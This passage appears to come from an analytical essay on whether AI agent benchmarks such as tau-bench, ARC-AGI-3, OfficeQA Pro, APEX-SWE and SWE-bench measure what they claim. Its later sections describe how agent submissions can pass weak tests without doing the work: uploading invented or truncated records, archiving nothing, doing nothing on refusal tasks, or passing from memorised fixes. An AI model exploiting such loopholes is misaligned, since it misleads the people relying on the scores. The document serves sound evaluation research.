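A detailed prompt can also save an agent a good deal of work. GDPval's prompts contain the full context of each task, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people in real jobs often have to work out the context themselves. To see how much this mattered, they shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

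Experts judged GPT-5's work worse with the shorter prompts, and the researchers report that the model struggled in particular to figure out the context. The original scores therefore don't support the claim that GPT-5 could do equally well with a vague request from a manager.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. Failing to find the right column in a spreadsheet is a different problem from choosing a reasonable format that the grader dislikes. The experiment also used an earlier version of the task set, so its results aren't directly comparable with GDPval's main scores.

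There is some evidence that the full prompts are realistic. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice. But an employee who receives such a brief also knows the company, the client and what happened last time. The shorter prompts may be unrealistic because an employee who didn't understand a request could ask about it, whereas GPT-5 had to submit its work without asking anything.

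### Simulated customers

Some benchmarks let the agent ask questions, so their designers have to decide who answers. Tau-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. A language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants. The agent can consult the company's database and must follow the company's policies. To pass, it has to leave the database in the correct final state and give the customer the required information.

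Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent, based on GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each one:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
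| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The agent scores almost nine points higher with the last simulated customer than with the first. With only three runs, some of the smaller differences could easily be chance. Seshadri and colleagues also caution that they can't tell whether newer models make better customers or have seen the tasks in training. Either way, when two agents are tested with different simulated customers, the difference in their scores may come from the customers.

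*UserProxyBench* (2026) found a wider range with a newer agent, based on GPT-5.5, whose average score ran from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. It also found that the simulators' most common fault was giving away information too early. A customer who gives an order number before the agent asks has done part of the agent's job. This fault hardly changed the agent's pass rate on average, so designers can't reliably detect it from the score. They would have to read the conversations before claiming that the agent knows what to ask.

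Seshadri and colleagues also brought in real people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which they had set by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The levels ran from 0% to 100% success in steps of 20, so the average with the simulated customer was 50% by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%. (The 67% to 76% in the table covers all 115 tasks and isn't a fair comparison.)

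The averages are fairly close partly because large differences in opposite directions canceled out. On tasks the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains some of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, making the task look impossible.

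The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark with a single simulated customer doesn't measure this variation, so its score doesn't support a claim that the agent serves all of a company's customers equally well.

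*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which also replaced tau-bench's simulated customer with people, notes that later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. These faults make the absolute scores less trustworthy, but they are less of a problem for comparisons that change only the customer, because the tasks and scoring stay the same.

### One model, two harnesses

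The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows an even larger effect, although it is a reasoning test and not a work benchmark. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A high score is weak evidence that a system can do office work, but the test is useful here because its organizers have run the same model in two harnesses.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC Prize's test in November 2026, according to the foundation's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it used a "provider adapter", a setup that uses features OpenAI designed for the model. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

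ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the previous version of the model, explains the two setups. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup uses an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

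The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. When the testers lowered GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from "max" to "low", its score fell from 62.7% to 17.5% on the standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.0% with the adapter. Someone who had tested only with the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort made almost no difference.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about which setup to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported how much an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained when the setup retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup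 along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different claims. A common harness suits comparisons of models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what a model will do in the developer's own software. ARC Prize now accepts that these are separate questions and has said its leaderboard will report both results with clear labels.

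ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, in the same column. Without the labels, a reader could easily take this for a 92-point improvement in the model. On the standard harness, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Doesn't every test simplify?

A benchmark designer could fairly object that no test can reproduce an office. An attempt to do so would be slow, expensive and almost impossible to repeat, and no description of a setting could list every condition. Simplifying the setting also has advantages. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, for example, could separate the difficulty of finding information from that of using it by giving some agents the right pages.

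Hua and colleagues ask designers to say whether the tested setting is the one their claim is about or a simpler version of it, but not to stop simplifying. If the claim is that an agent can answer questions from prepared pages, then supplying prepared pages is not a simplification. But it is a problem to use the same score to claim that the agent can research a question in an archive.

A benchmark paper needs to declare how it simplifies the work, but doing so doesn't make a broader claim true. Patwardhan and colleagues state that GDPval's tasks are precisely specified and allow only one attempt. Citing the scores as evidence about vaguely specified work is still a mistake.

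A broader claim needs evidence that the difference between the two settings doesn't matter. Sometimes a simple comparison can provide it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues presented tables to an agent as HTML and as Markdown, and found only a slight advantage for HTML. The score would therefore probably change little in an office that uses the other format. But the comparison has to test the difference in question. Scores on tau-bench were nearly identical whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, but this doesn't show that either model behaves like a real customer.

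When the difference matters, designers can test both settings and report the scores separately. Suppose an agent correctly reconciles 95% of tidy batches of invoices and 60% of messy ones. A company where a quarter of the batches are tidy could expect the agent to get about 69% right overall (0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 60%), as long as its messy batches resemble the ones in the test.

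## What the work must leave behind

Suppose an agent in accounts payable changes a supplier's bank account number in the company's files. The new number is correct, and the next payment arrives. But the agent has overwritten the old number without recording when it made the change or who asked for it. Fraudsters often send companies false bank details, so six months later an auditor asks why the number changed, and nobody can tell from the record.

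Everything the agent entered was right, but the job was unfinished. A grader who looks only at the content will miss this kind of problem. Hua and colleagues describe two general forms of it: figures without a source, which nobody can check, and updates without a log of changes, which nobody can audit.

### Visible output and required work product

A system's visible output is the content it produces, such as an answer, a paragraph or a piece of code. The required work product usually includes this output but may also include links to sources, a record of changes, the assumptions behind a conclusion or a note of the remaining work.

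In an example from Hua and colleagues, a system receives an outdated document and newer sources, and returns a rewritten paragraph. The person approving the revision also needs to see which passages changed, what each change was based on, and whether the citations still match the text. A grader could give the paragraph full marks for accuracy and style without checking whether that person has enough information to approve it.

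The requirements depend on the activity. Hua and colleagues list them for all 18 of their activities, and these four differ a good deal:

| Activity | Typical visible output | What else the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A finding | Sources, assumptions, and reasoning that a reviewer can verify |
| Record-keeping | An updated record | Its version, the origin of the new information, the fields that changed, how long to keep it and how to find it again |
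| Advising | A recommendation | The facts of the case, the alternatives considered, the risks and uncertainties, and the limits of the advice |
| Troubleshooting | A fix | The diagnosis, the evidence for it, and a check that the problem is gone |

The reader of an analysis mostly needs to be able to trace it back to the evidence. A record also has to serve people who will look for it years later, so it needs a retention period. Advice that is sound in general can be wrong for a particular client, so the product has to include the client's circumstances. In troubleshooting, a repair script can run without an error but fail to fix the fault, so someone has to retest the system afterwards.

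These lists are suggestions for benchmark designers, and some recipients may need less. A manager who wants a rough figure to mention in a meeting may need only that figure.

### Where a requirement comes from

It would be unfair to blame a benchmark's designers for every need that a reader can think of. Hua and colleagues therefore ask where each requirement comes from. There are three possibilities:

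- **The task states it.** The task includes the attached files as well as the prompt. If an attached company policy requires employees to log every change, then logging is a stated requirement even if the prompt never mentions it.
- **The benchmark's own claim states it.** For example, the designers may have announced that they are testing "auditable record-keeping".
- **A reader infers it from the wider workflow.** Someone will eventually audit the supplier file, so the reader concludes that the change needs a log, although neither the task nor the designers mentioned one.

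The rule for classifying a requirement then has four steps:

1. Describe the requirement specifically enough that someone could tell whether a submission meets it.
2. Look for it in the task and in the designers' claim, and note the words that state it. If neither contains it, it is an inference from the workflow.
3. Find out whether the grading checks it.
4. If the grading doesn't check it, call it an evaluation gap if the task or the claim states it, and a scope boundary if it is only an inference.

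Suppose the prompt tells the agent to log the new bank details, but the grader checks only the account number. The missing check is an evaluation gap, but it would be a scope boundary if neither the task nor the claim mentioned a log. In both cases, the score supports the claim that the agent entered the right number. As in the invoice test, better grading would close the gap but not move the boundary. Designers can also close a gap by dropping the requirement.

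### Defense spending in 1940 and 1953

Question UID0005, the defense-spending question from OfficeQA Pro, is a harder case. It asks for the inflation-adjusted difference between US spending on national defense in 1940 and in 1953. The system has to add up the figures reported for each calendar month of each year. It must then adjust the two totals using the annual average of CPI-U, a consumer price index, as published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and round the result to two decimal places.

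Let *D* be a year's total spending and *P* the average price index for that year. On the most natural reading, which puts both years in 1953 dollars, the answer is

|*D*₁₉₅₃ − *D*₁₉₄₀ × *P*₁₉₅₃ / *P*₁₉₄₀|

The calculation uses 24 monthly figures from two bulletins, plus two index values from the web, and produces one number. The grader compares that number with the answer key and, in the standard setting, allows no error.

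In the instructions reproduced in *OfficeQA Pro*, Databricks asks its agents to give their final reasoning, "including steps & sources used", in one field and the number in another, but only the number affects the score.

The designers' claim matters too. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* presents the benchmark as a stand-in for valuable work that the company's customers do, which it calls "grounded reasoning": answering questions on the basis of a collection of documents. With the task and the claim in hand, the rule gives these results:

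| Requirement | Where it appears | Does the grading check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number, to two decimal places | The question | Yes | Part of the supported claim |
| Use of the monthly figures and the named index | The question | Only through the number | Small evaluation gap |
| An answer based on the documents | Databricks' claim | Only through the number | Small evaluation gap |
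| Steps and sources | Databricks' instructions to agents | No | Evaluation gap |
| A memo that a colleague could review | Neither, on a narrow reading of the claim | No | Scope boundary |
| A supervisor's approval and a filed copy | Neither | No | Scope boundary |

The May version of the framework, which didn't yet separate gaps from boundaries, simply called the lack of a reviewable product "the remaining gap".

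Two of the gaps are small because an exact answer is good indirect evidence of how the agent found it. An agent that used the wrong months or a different price index would almost certainly get a different number. An agent might instead have remembered the answer, but this seems rare, since scores without the documents were under 3%.

A correct answer would be much weaker evidence that the agent had read the bulletins if the grader accepted anything within 5% of the correct figure. With that tolerance, models without documents got between 17% and 24% of the *OfficeQA Pro* questions right, because they could make reasonable estimates from what they remembered.

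The missing check on steps and sources is a larger gap, since an agent can omit or invent them and still get full marks. Whether the task requires them also depends on who runs the test, because that requirement comes from Databricks' instructions, and another tester could give an agent the question without those instructions.

Sometimes designers can close such a gap by making the source part of the answer. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, which announces the benchmark's successor, includes a question that asks for John Jay's total earnings as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793 and for the numbers of the warrants that authorized the payments. A grader can check the warrant numbers against a key as easily as the total, and a reader can use them to find the payments in the accounts.

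### Checking a number and checking a memo

If an analyst's supervisor receives only a number as the answer to UID0005, they can't see which bulletins it came from or which year's dollars it is in, so they have to redo the whole calculation to check it. The number may not even have a unit, because the question doesn't specify one.

An experiment in *OfficeQA Pro* gives some idea of how much time that would take. Three people who had helped write questions for the benchmark, and so knew the documents, each answered 30 questions from a larger set that included easier ones. They averaged 31.4 minutes per question and got 34.6% right when they had to search the whole archive, compared with 19.2 minutes and 51.1% when they had the right pages.

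This suggests that naming the pages would save a reviewer time and prevent some mistakes. But the experiment measured answering, which isn't quite the same as checking someone else's answer. The participants also did the archive version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Even when they had the right pages, their most common mistake was to choose a figure subtly different from the one they needed, such as total public debt instead of total interest-bearing public debt. A reviewer who repeats the work from scratch could easily make the same kind of mistake, and then wouldn't know which answer was wrong.

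A memo would make the supervisor's job much easier. It could list the 24 monthly figures with the bulletin and page for each, then give the two sums, the index values and where the analyst found them, the formula, and the year whose dollars the answer uses. The supervisor could then look for particular errors:

- **The wrong period.** For a simpler question about 1940 alone, Databricks warns that the annual totals in the Treasury's table are for fiscal years, which then began in July. Six months made a great difference at the time. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures* series for national defense, spending rose from $1.954 billion in 1940 to $7.958 billion in 1941. A list that runs from January to December shows at once that the analyst used the calendar year.
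- **The wrong definition.** For 1939, the same series gives $1.312 billion. The bureau's broader series, *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, gives $1.667 billion, or 27% more. Both series carry the label "national defense". A supervisor who compares an unsourced figure with one of them can't tell a mistake from a difference in definition.
- **A misread figure.** In a table of monthly spending from 1940 to 1943, Databricks' own parsing software got two months wrong, July 1941 and May 1942. Neither would affect UID0005, but the same error in a 1940 figure would. With a memo, the supervisor could find and correct that one line.
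- **A superseded source.** On another question, an agent used the June 2010 bulletin when the revised figures were in the September issue. Its total was off by $21 million, in a sum that ran to trillions. Nobody would notice that from the total, but someone who knew about the revision could spot the wrong issue in a list of sources.

A memo can still be wrong, and an agent can cite a page that doesn't contain the figure, but the supervisor can find this out by opening the page. So a grader who wants to give credit for sources has to look at some of them rather than just count the citations.

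Databricks reports that its reviewers examined the answer, the reasoning and the cited evidence together when they selected questions for the second version of OfficeQA Pro. It scores the systems it tests, however, by exact match on the answer alone. This is a reasonable way to check an answer when the grader has a key. A supervisor in an office has no key and has to rely on the sources instead.

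### What "work product" means in educational testing

The term "work product" also appears in evidence-centered design, Robert Mislevy and colleagues' approach to building educational tests. Test designers start with what they want to say about a test-taker, decide what behavior would be evidence for it, and write tasks that bring out that behavior. The work product is whatever the test-taker leaves behind, such as an essay or a worked solution. As Hua and colleagues point out, the product matters in this approach for what it reveals about the test-taker, whereas their framework is concerned with what the recipient needs.

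Judging a worker's ability and using the work often require the same material. A math teacher asks students to show their working to see whether they understand the method, and a supervisor asks an analyst for the same thing to check the result. But some material is useful mainly for one of these purposes. A log of an agent's failed searches could reveal a lot about its ability to do research, although the supervisor has no use for it. The retention date on a record reveals almost nothing about ability, but without it the records office may destroy the file too early.

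The better approach depends on the claim. The bare number may be enough evidence that a model can find figures in an archive. To claim that the model can do an analyst's work, a designer also has to know what the analyst's colleagues need from that work.

### Objections to the rule

The rule seems to reward designers for claiming little. Databricks could describe UID0005 as a test of whether agents return the right number and delete the request for steps and sources. That would remove two of the evaluation gaps in the table, although the grader would check nothing new. If buyers ranked benchmarks by number of gaps, designers would have a reason to write vague prompts.

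But the unchecked requirements would only move from the list of gaps to the list of scope boundaries. A supervisor would still need the missing sources, and the score would support no stronger a claim than before, so buyers should compare what the benchmarks' scores support and ignore the number of gaps. Narrowing a claim is still an improvement, because fewer people will expect the score to show something it doesn't.

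Readers may also disagree about what a claim covers. *OfficeQA Pro* describes the benchmark as a test of "end-to-end real-world enterprise capabilities of agents across document-intensive workflows". One reader may think "end-to-end" covers everything from reading the documents to calculating the answer. Another may think a workflow hasn't ended until a colleague can use the result. On that second reading, the missing memo is an evaluation gap and the table above is wrong.

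The first reading has better support, because elsewhere the paper uses "end-to-end" for parsing, retrieval and computation that lead to a final answer. But the second is a natural way to read the sentence on its own. Quoting the exact words shows what the readers disagree about, and Databricks could settle it by rewriting one sentence. Both readers can agree that the score doesn't show that agents write reviewable memos, and they disagree only about whether Databricks should have checked.

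The hardest problem is deciding what recipients need. A journalist may want a page reference for the defense figure, while an economist may want all 24 monthly values. Someone who dislikes a benchmark could keep inventing needs. The rule gives designers some protection against this, because a need that someone has only inferred can produce a scope boundary but never an evaluation gap. Designers still can't use the rule to determine which needs are real.

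For that, they would have to ask the recipients or, better, watch them use the product. In UID0005, they could give some reviewers only the number and others the memo, plant an error in half of the answers, and record how many errors each group caught and how long it took. If the memo made no difference, the designers could reasonably drop it from the required product.

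## Scoring by automated tests and answer keys

Most designers write a program to mark submissions, because a benchmark can produce thousands of them for an expert to check by hand. The program marks the same submission the same way every time and costs little to run again, but it can only check what its author thought to specify.

### Three kinds of automatic check

Coding benchmarks mostly use executable tests, which run the submitted code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers working with OpenAI selected from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two groups of tests. One group fails on the faulty code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards,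 to show that the fix hasn't broken anything else those tests cover. The agent never sees the tests, and its change to the code has to pass all of them. Such tests can detect wrong behavior only on the inputs they try, and they don't show whether another programmer could understand the code.

An end-state check grades what the agent has left in a system, as tau-bench does by comparing the airline's database with the correct final version. This is fair to agents that reach the right result by an unusual route. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that the designer has to list every acceptable end state and check the parts of the system that should stay the same. If the check covers only the new reservation, an agent can pass even if it also canceled someone else's.

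In answer matching, the grader extracts an answer from the submission and compares it with a key. If the answer is a number, the grader can accept any *x* for which |*x* − *k*| ≤ *t*|*k*|, where *k* is the correct value and *t* is the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the grader rejects harmlessly rounded answers, but a generous tolerance lets guesses pass, as happened with the Treasury questions at 5%.

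Text is harder to match. If the answer must match the key exactly, "86,400 dollars" fails when the key is "$86,400". If the key only has to appear somewhere in the answer, "not compliant" passes when the key is "compliant", and so does an answer that lists every possibility. Zhu and colleagues also cite a finding that graders' unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

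### How APEX-SWE marks its tasks

APEX-SWE combines executable tests with end-state checks. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks and training data, built it with Cognition, which has its own coding model in the rankings. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of task. In an Integration task, the agent connects several services, such as a customer database, a help desk and an imitation of Amazon's cloud. In an Observability task, it uses logs and developers' chat messages to find and fix a fault in a running system. The leaderboard uses 100 private tasks of each kind, and another 25 of each are public.

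The agent has an hour, a terminal, file tools and access to the services. For Integration tasks, the tests then query the services directly, for example to check whether a record exists. Observability tasks use two groups of tests, as SWE-bench does. The published score, Pass@1, is the average pass rate over three runs.

Each task also has a rubric, which a language model uses to judge qualities such as error handling. Kottamasu and colleagues report that these marks don't count toward the leaderboard, but the FAQ in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* describes a model grading the work with expert-written rubrics. Hua and colleagues examined the public grading code and found that only the tests determine a pass. A buyer who read only the FAQ could easily think the score covers more of the product than it does.

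The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 40.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 67.6%, plus or minus 5.9 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 66.4% and Claude Opus 5 with 63.7%. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order of these three, but the improvement since the original paper is much larger than those margins.

For every Integration task, engineers wrote a reference solution and confirmed that it passed all the tests. This shows that a correct solution can pass, but not that a wrong one will fail.

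### Uploading users.csv

The APEX-SWE task about user records is one of the public Integration tasks. The agent's script has to upload a local file, users.csv, to a storage path containing the date. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives at the right path. Hua and colleagues ran the reference script and three altered versions:

| What the script uploads | Six public tests | With one added check |
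|---|---|---|
| The records in users.csv (reference script) | Pass | Pass |
| Five invented users | Pass | Fail |
| Only the first record | Pass | Fail |
| All the records, with scrambled email addresses | Pass | Fail |

The added check is a single assertion that compares the uploaded rows with those in users.csv. It closes the evaluation gap without changing the task.

If a company used the third script for its backups, the script would write a new file every day, in the right place and with the right columns, but with only one customer's data. The company might not notice until it needed to restore the rest.

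The rubric wouldn't reliably catch this either. It checks whether the script reads users.csv, but not whether the uploaded rows match the file, and a script can read the file and then upload something else.

### The audit of 25 tasks

The upload task is one of the 13, out of 25 public Integration tasks, where Hua and colleagues found that altered content could pass. For each of the 25, they identified the main deliverable and the source that determines its contents, such as a data file or the records already in a service. They then coded the tests by how much of that content they check:

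| Level | Rule | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The tests check everything the source determines | 12 | Copying one help-desk ticket to another system |
| Partial | They check some of it | 10 | Listing a program's software packages: the tests check the latest version only in the first row |
| None | They check only things that don't depend on the source, such as whether a file exists | 3 | Archiving help-desk tickets: the tests compare no ticket with the help desk |

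The last two levels make up the 13. A task can count as "partial" even if the tests check very little of it. The upload task, for example, is in this group only because the tests check the column headings, which also appear in users.csv.

Hua and colleagues judged most of the 13 by reading the code, but they confirmed two, the upload task and the ticket archive, by running scripts. The ticket archive script passed all 14 tests without opening the help desk. It uploaded a file with headings but no tickets and reported that it had archived nothing.

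Two members of the team coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25 (84%). Two coders who used each code as often as they did would agree on about 41% of the tasks by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.73. After the team settled the four disagreements and clarified its definitions, a third member matched the final codes on all 25 tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had clarified the definitions using the same tasks.

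Even "full" doesn't mean the tests check everything. In a task about closing a customer's account, they check the right record but not whether the script also changes other customers' records.

### Why lists get the weakest checks

Ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produce a collection of records. This is probably because full tests for collections take more work to write. A test writer can put a single correct value into the test, but for a report on every customer they have to work out the correct answer for each row, which can mean solving the task a second time.

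The tests contain several shortcuts that avoid this work. The package test checks the latest version for only one row. In a task about emailing shoppers who left without paying, the test checks that the message contains a dollar sign, but doesn't check the amount. Another task asks for a health score for each customer, based on their orders and support tickets. Its test checks that the scores follow from the counts in the report, but doesn't compare those counts with the orders and tickets. An agent could invent the counts, do the arithmetic correctly and pass.

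The upload task needed no such shortcut, since all the correct rows were already in a file that the test could read.

Agents do make this kind of mistake. Kottamasu and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to find products running low and send an email about them. The script reported three products when six were running low. The tests checked the count, so the agent failed, but a test that checked only for an email would have passed it.

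Measuring how many points such errors add to published scores would require marking the agents' submissions again with stronger tests. The private tasks may also have better tests than the public ones. All eleven models in the original paper scored higher on the public tasks, averaging 40.7% on those and 27.9% on the private ones. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute this to the small public sample, but since every model did better, the public tasks were probably easier as well.

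### An agent that does nothing

Tau-bench's airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replies passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that in 38% of the airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request and change nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The end state is correct in these tasks, but no one can tell from it whether the agent looked up the ticket, understood the rule or told the customer. Designers can detect the problem by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score next to the others. They could fix it by also requiring the agent to give the customer the correct reason for the refusal.

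Zhu and colleagues included this case in a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, for which they wrote a three-part checklist. The first part, outcome validity, is whether a pass means that the agent completed the task. The second, task validity, is whether an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The third, reporting, includes whether the designers disclose known faults and compare results with simple baselines. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

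Faults in a benchmark can make scores too high or too low. KernelBench tests code for graphics chips on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers, not the shape or memory layout of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, some browser tasks used live websites that later changed. The changes broke 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one agent's score in the browser section by 28 points.

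*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score also misleads when an agent can earn it without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench takes its tests from the developers who fixed the original faults. They wrote the tests to confirm their own fixes, so a different fix can fail even if it is just as good.

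In one task, users of the code checker Pylint wanted its diagrams to show the types declared in their code. The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, which the tests load by name. That name isn't in the description given to the agent, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests run it. In another task, the agent's instructions describe one problem, but the tests check for three related ones because the developers had fixed them all in a single change.

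OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify, and in 18.8% they required extra functions. Another 5.1% had other problems.

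The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks only. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share for the whole benchmark could be higher because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

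Some of these tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test expects two. But the 30% also includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so it doesn't mean that scores should be 30 points higher. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

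### An independent estimate

OpenAI has an interest in blaming a faulty benchmark for its models' failures, but researchers at Purdue University reached similar results by a different method. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the instructions but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. The researchers flagged a task as too strict when both answers were no.

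On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the tasks with sound tests. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks could be harder, so the researchers had a model loosen their tests and marked 2,186 failed patches again, of which 61% passed. Some of those patches may still have been wrong, because loosening a test can also let incorrect patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests for unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The large difference still suggests that many of the rejected patches were good.

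These results also make an older estimate look too low. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, after reviewing 40 that the top systems had failed.

### When strict tests reward memory

An overly strict test lowers some models' scores more than others. A model trained on the developers' fix may have memorized the function name that the test requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the instructions didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the developers might have added this parameter in a later version of the software.

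Mercor reports 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5.5. That is about nine failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 73 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found seriously flawed. The model could have passed many of these from memory, but some passes may be good guesses. Aggarwal and Hu found that nearly all the top systems passed a few tasks with overly strict tests, apparently because agents tend to make the choices the tests expect. In either case, the score reflects more than the ability to fix a fault from its description.

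### Errors in both directions

A benchmark can have tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient, and the two errors can hide each other. Let *q* be the share of an agent's submissions that are correct, *r* the share of correct submissions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong submissions that they accept. Then

score = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose half of an agent's work is correct, and the automated scoring fails 20% of correct work and passes 20% of wrong work. The score is 40% + 10% = 50%, which matches the true share of correct work, but one in five passes is for wrong work. If a later agent gets 90% right, its score is 72% + 2% = 74%, so a real improvement of 40 points raises the score by only 24.

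Making tests stricter so that they reject more wrong patches can also make them reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, assuming that correct patches always pass the developers' tests and that wrong ones sometimes do too. OpenAI's audit had already shown that the developers' tests often reject correct patches. At first, the new tests could do the same, because in 53 of the 500 tasks they required features specific to the developers' own fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers revised or removed those tests, and the final version rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

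That is a loss of about 73 tasks for each of the 30 submissions. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that their looser tests would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the top 30. The two studies may not have used the same submissions, so their results can't simply be added together. Each correction is large enough to change the rankings, and in the first study all 30 submissions changed rank.

Designers therefore need to try their tests on wrong work that should fail and on unusual but correct work that should pass. The altered upload scripts are an example of such wrong work. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did what the instructions asked but failed because the test also required a formatting choice from the developers' fix. The patches passed after the benchmark's designers corrected the test.

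### Repeatability and coverage

An automated test gives the same result each time, even when that result is wrong. Caban (2026) notes in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement between raters is undefined when a single fixed rule does the scoring, because there is no second rater. Hua and colleagues found ambiguities in their own definitions when they disagreed about four tasks. But a program that wrongly accepts an empty ticket archive will accept it every time, and the error won't be visible in the scores.

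Better tests could cover much more of the product and still be repeatable. The check added to the upload task is as repeatable as the original six. Other qualities are much harder to test, such as whether the next engineer could maintain the script or whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. APEX-SWE's rubrics are meant to cover some of these qualities, and their results can differ sharply from those of the tests. On Integration tasks, Kimi K2 Instruct earned 75.0% of the rubric marks but passed only 18.3% of the tasks. The two scores alone don't show whether the model wrote sound code that missed one required detail or the rubric was too generous.

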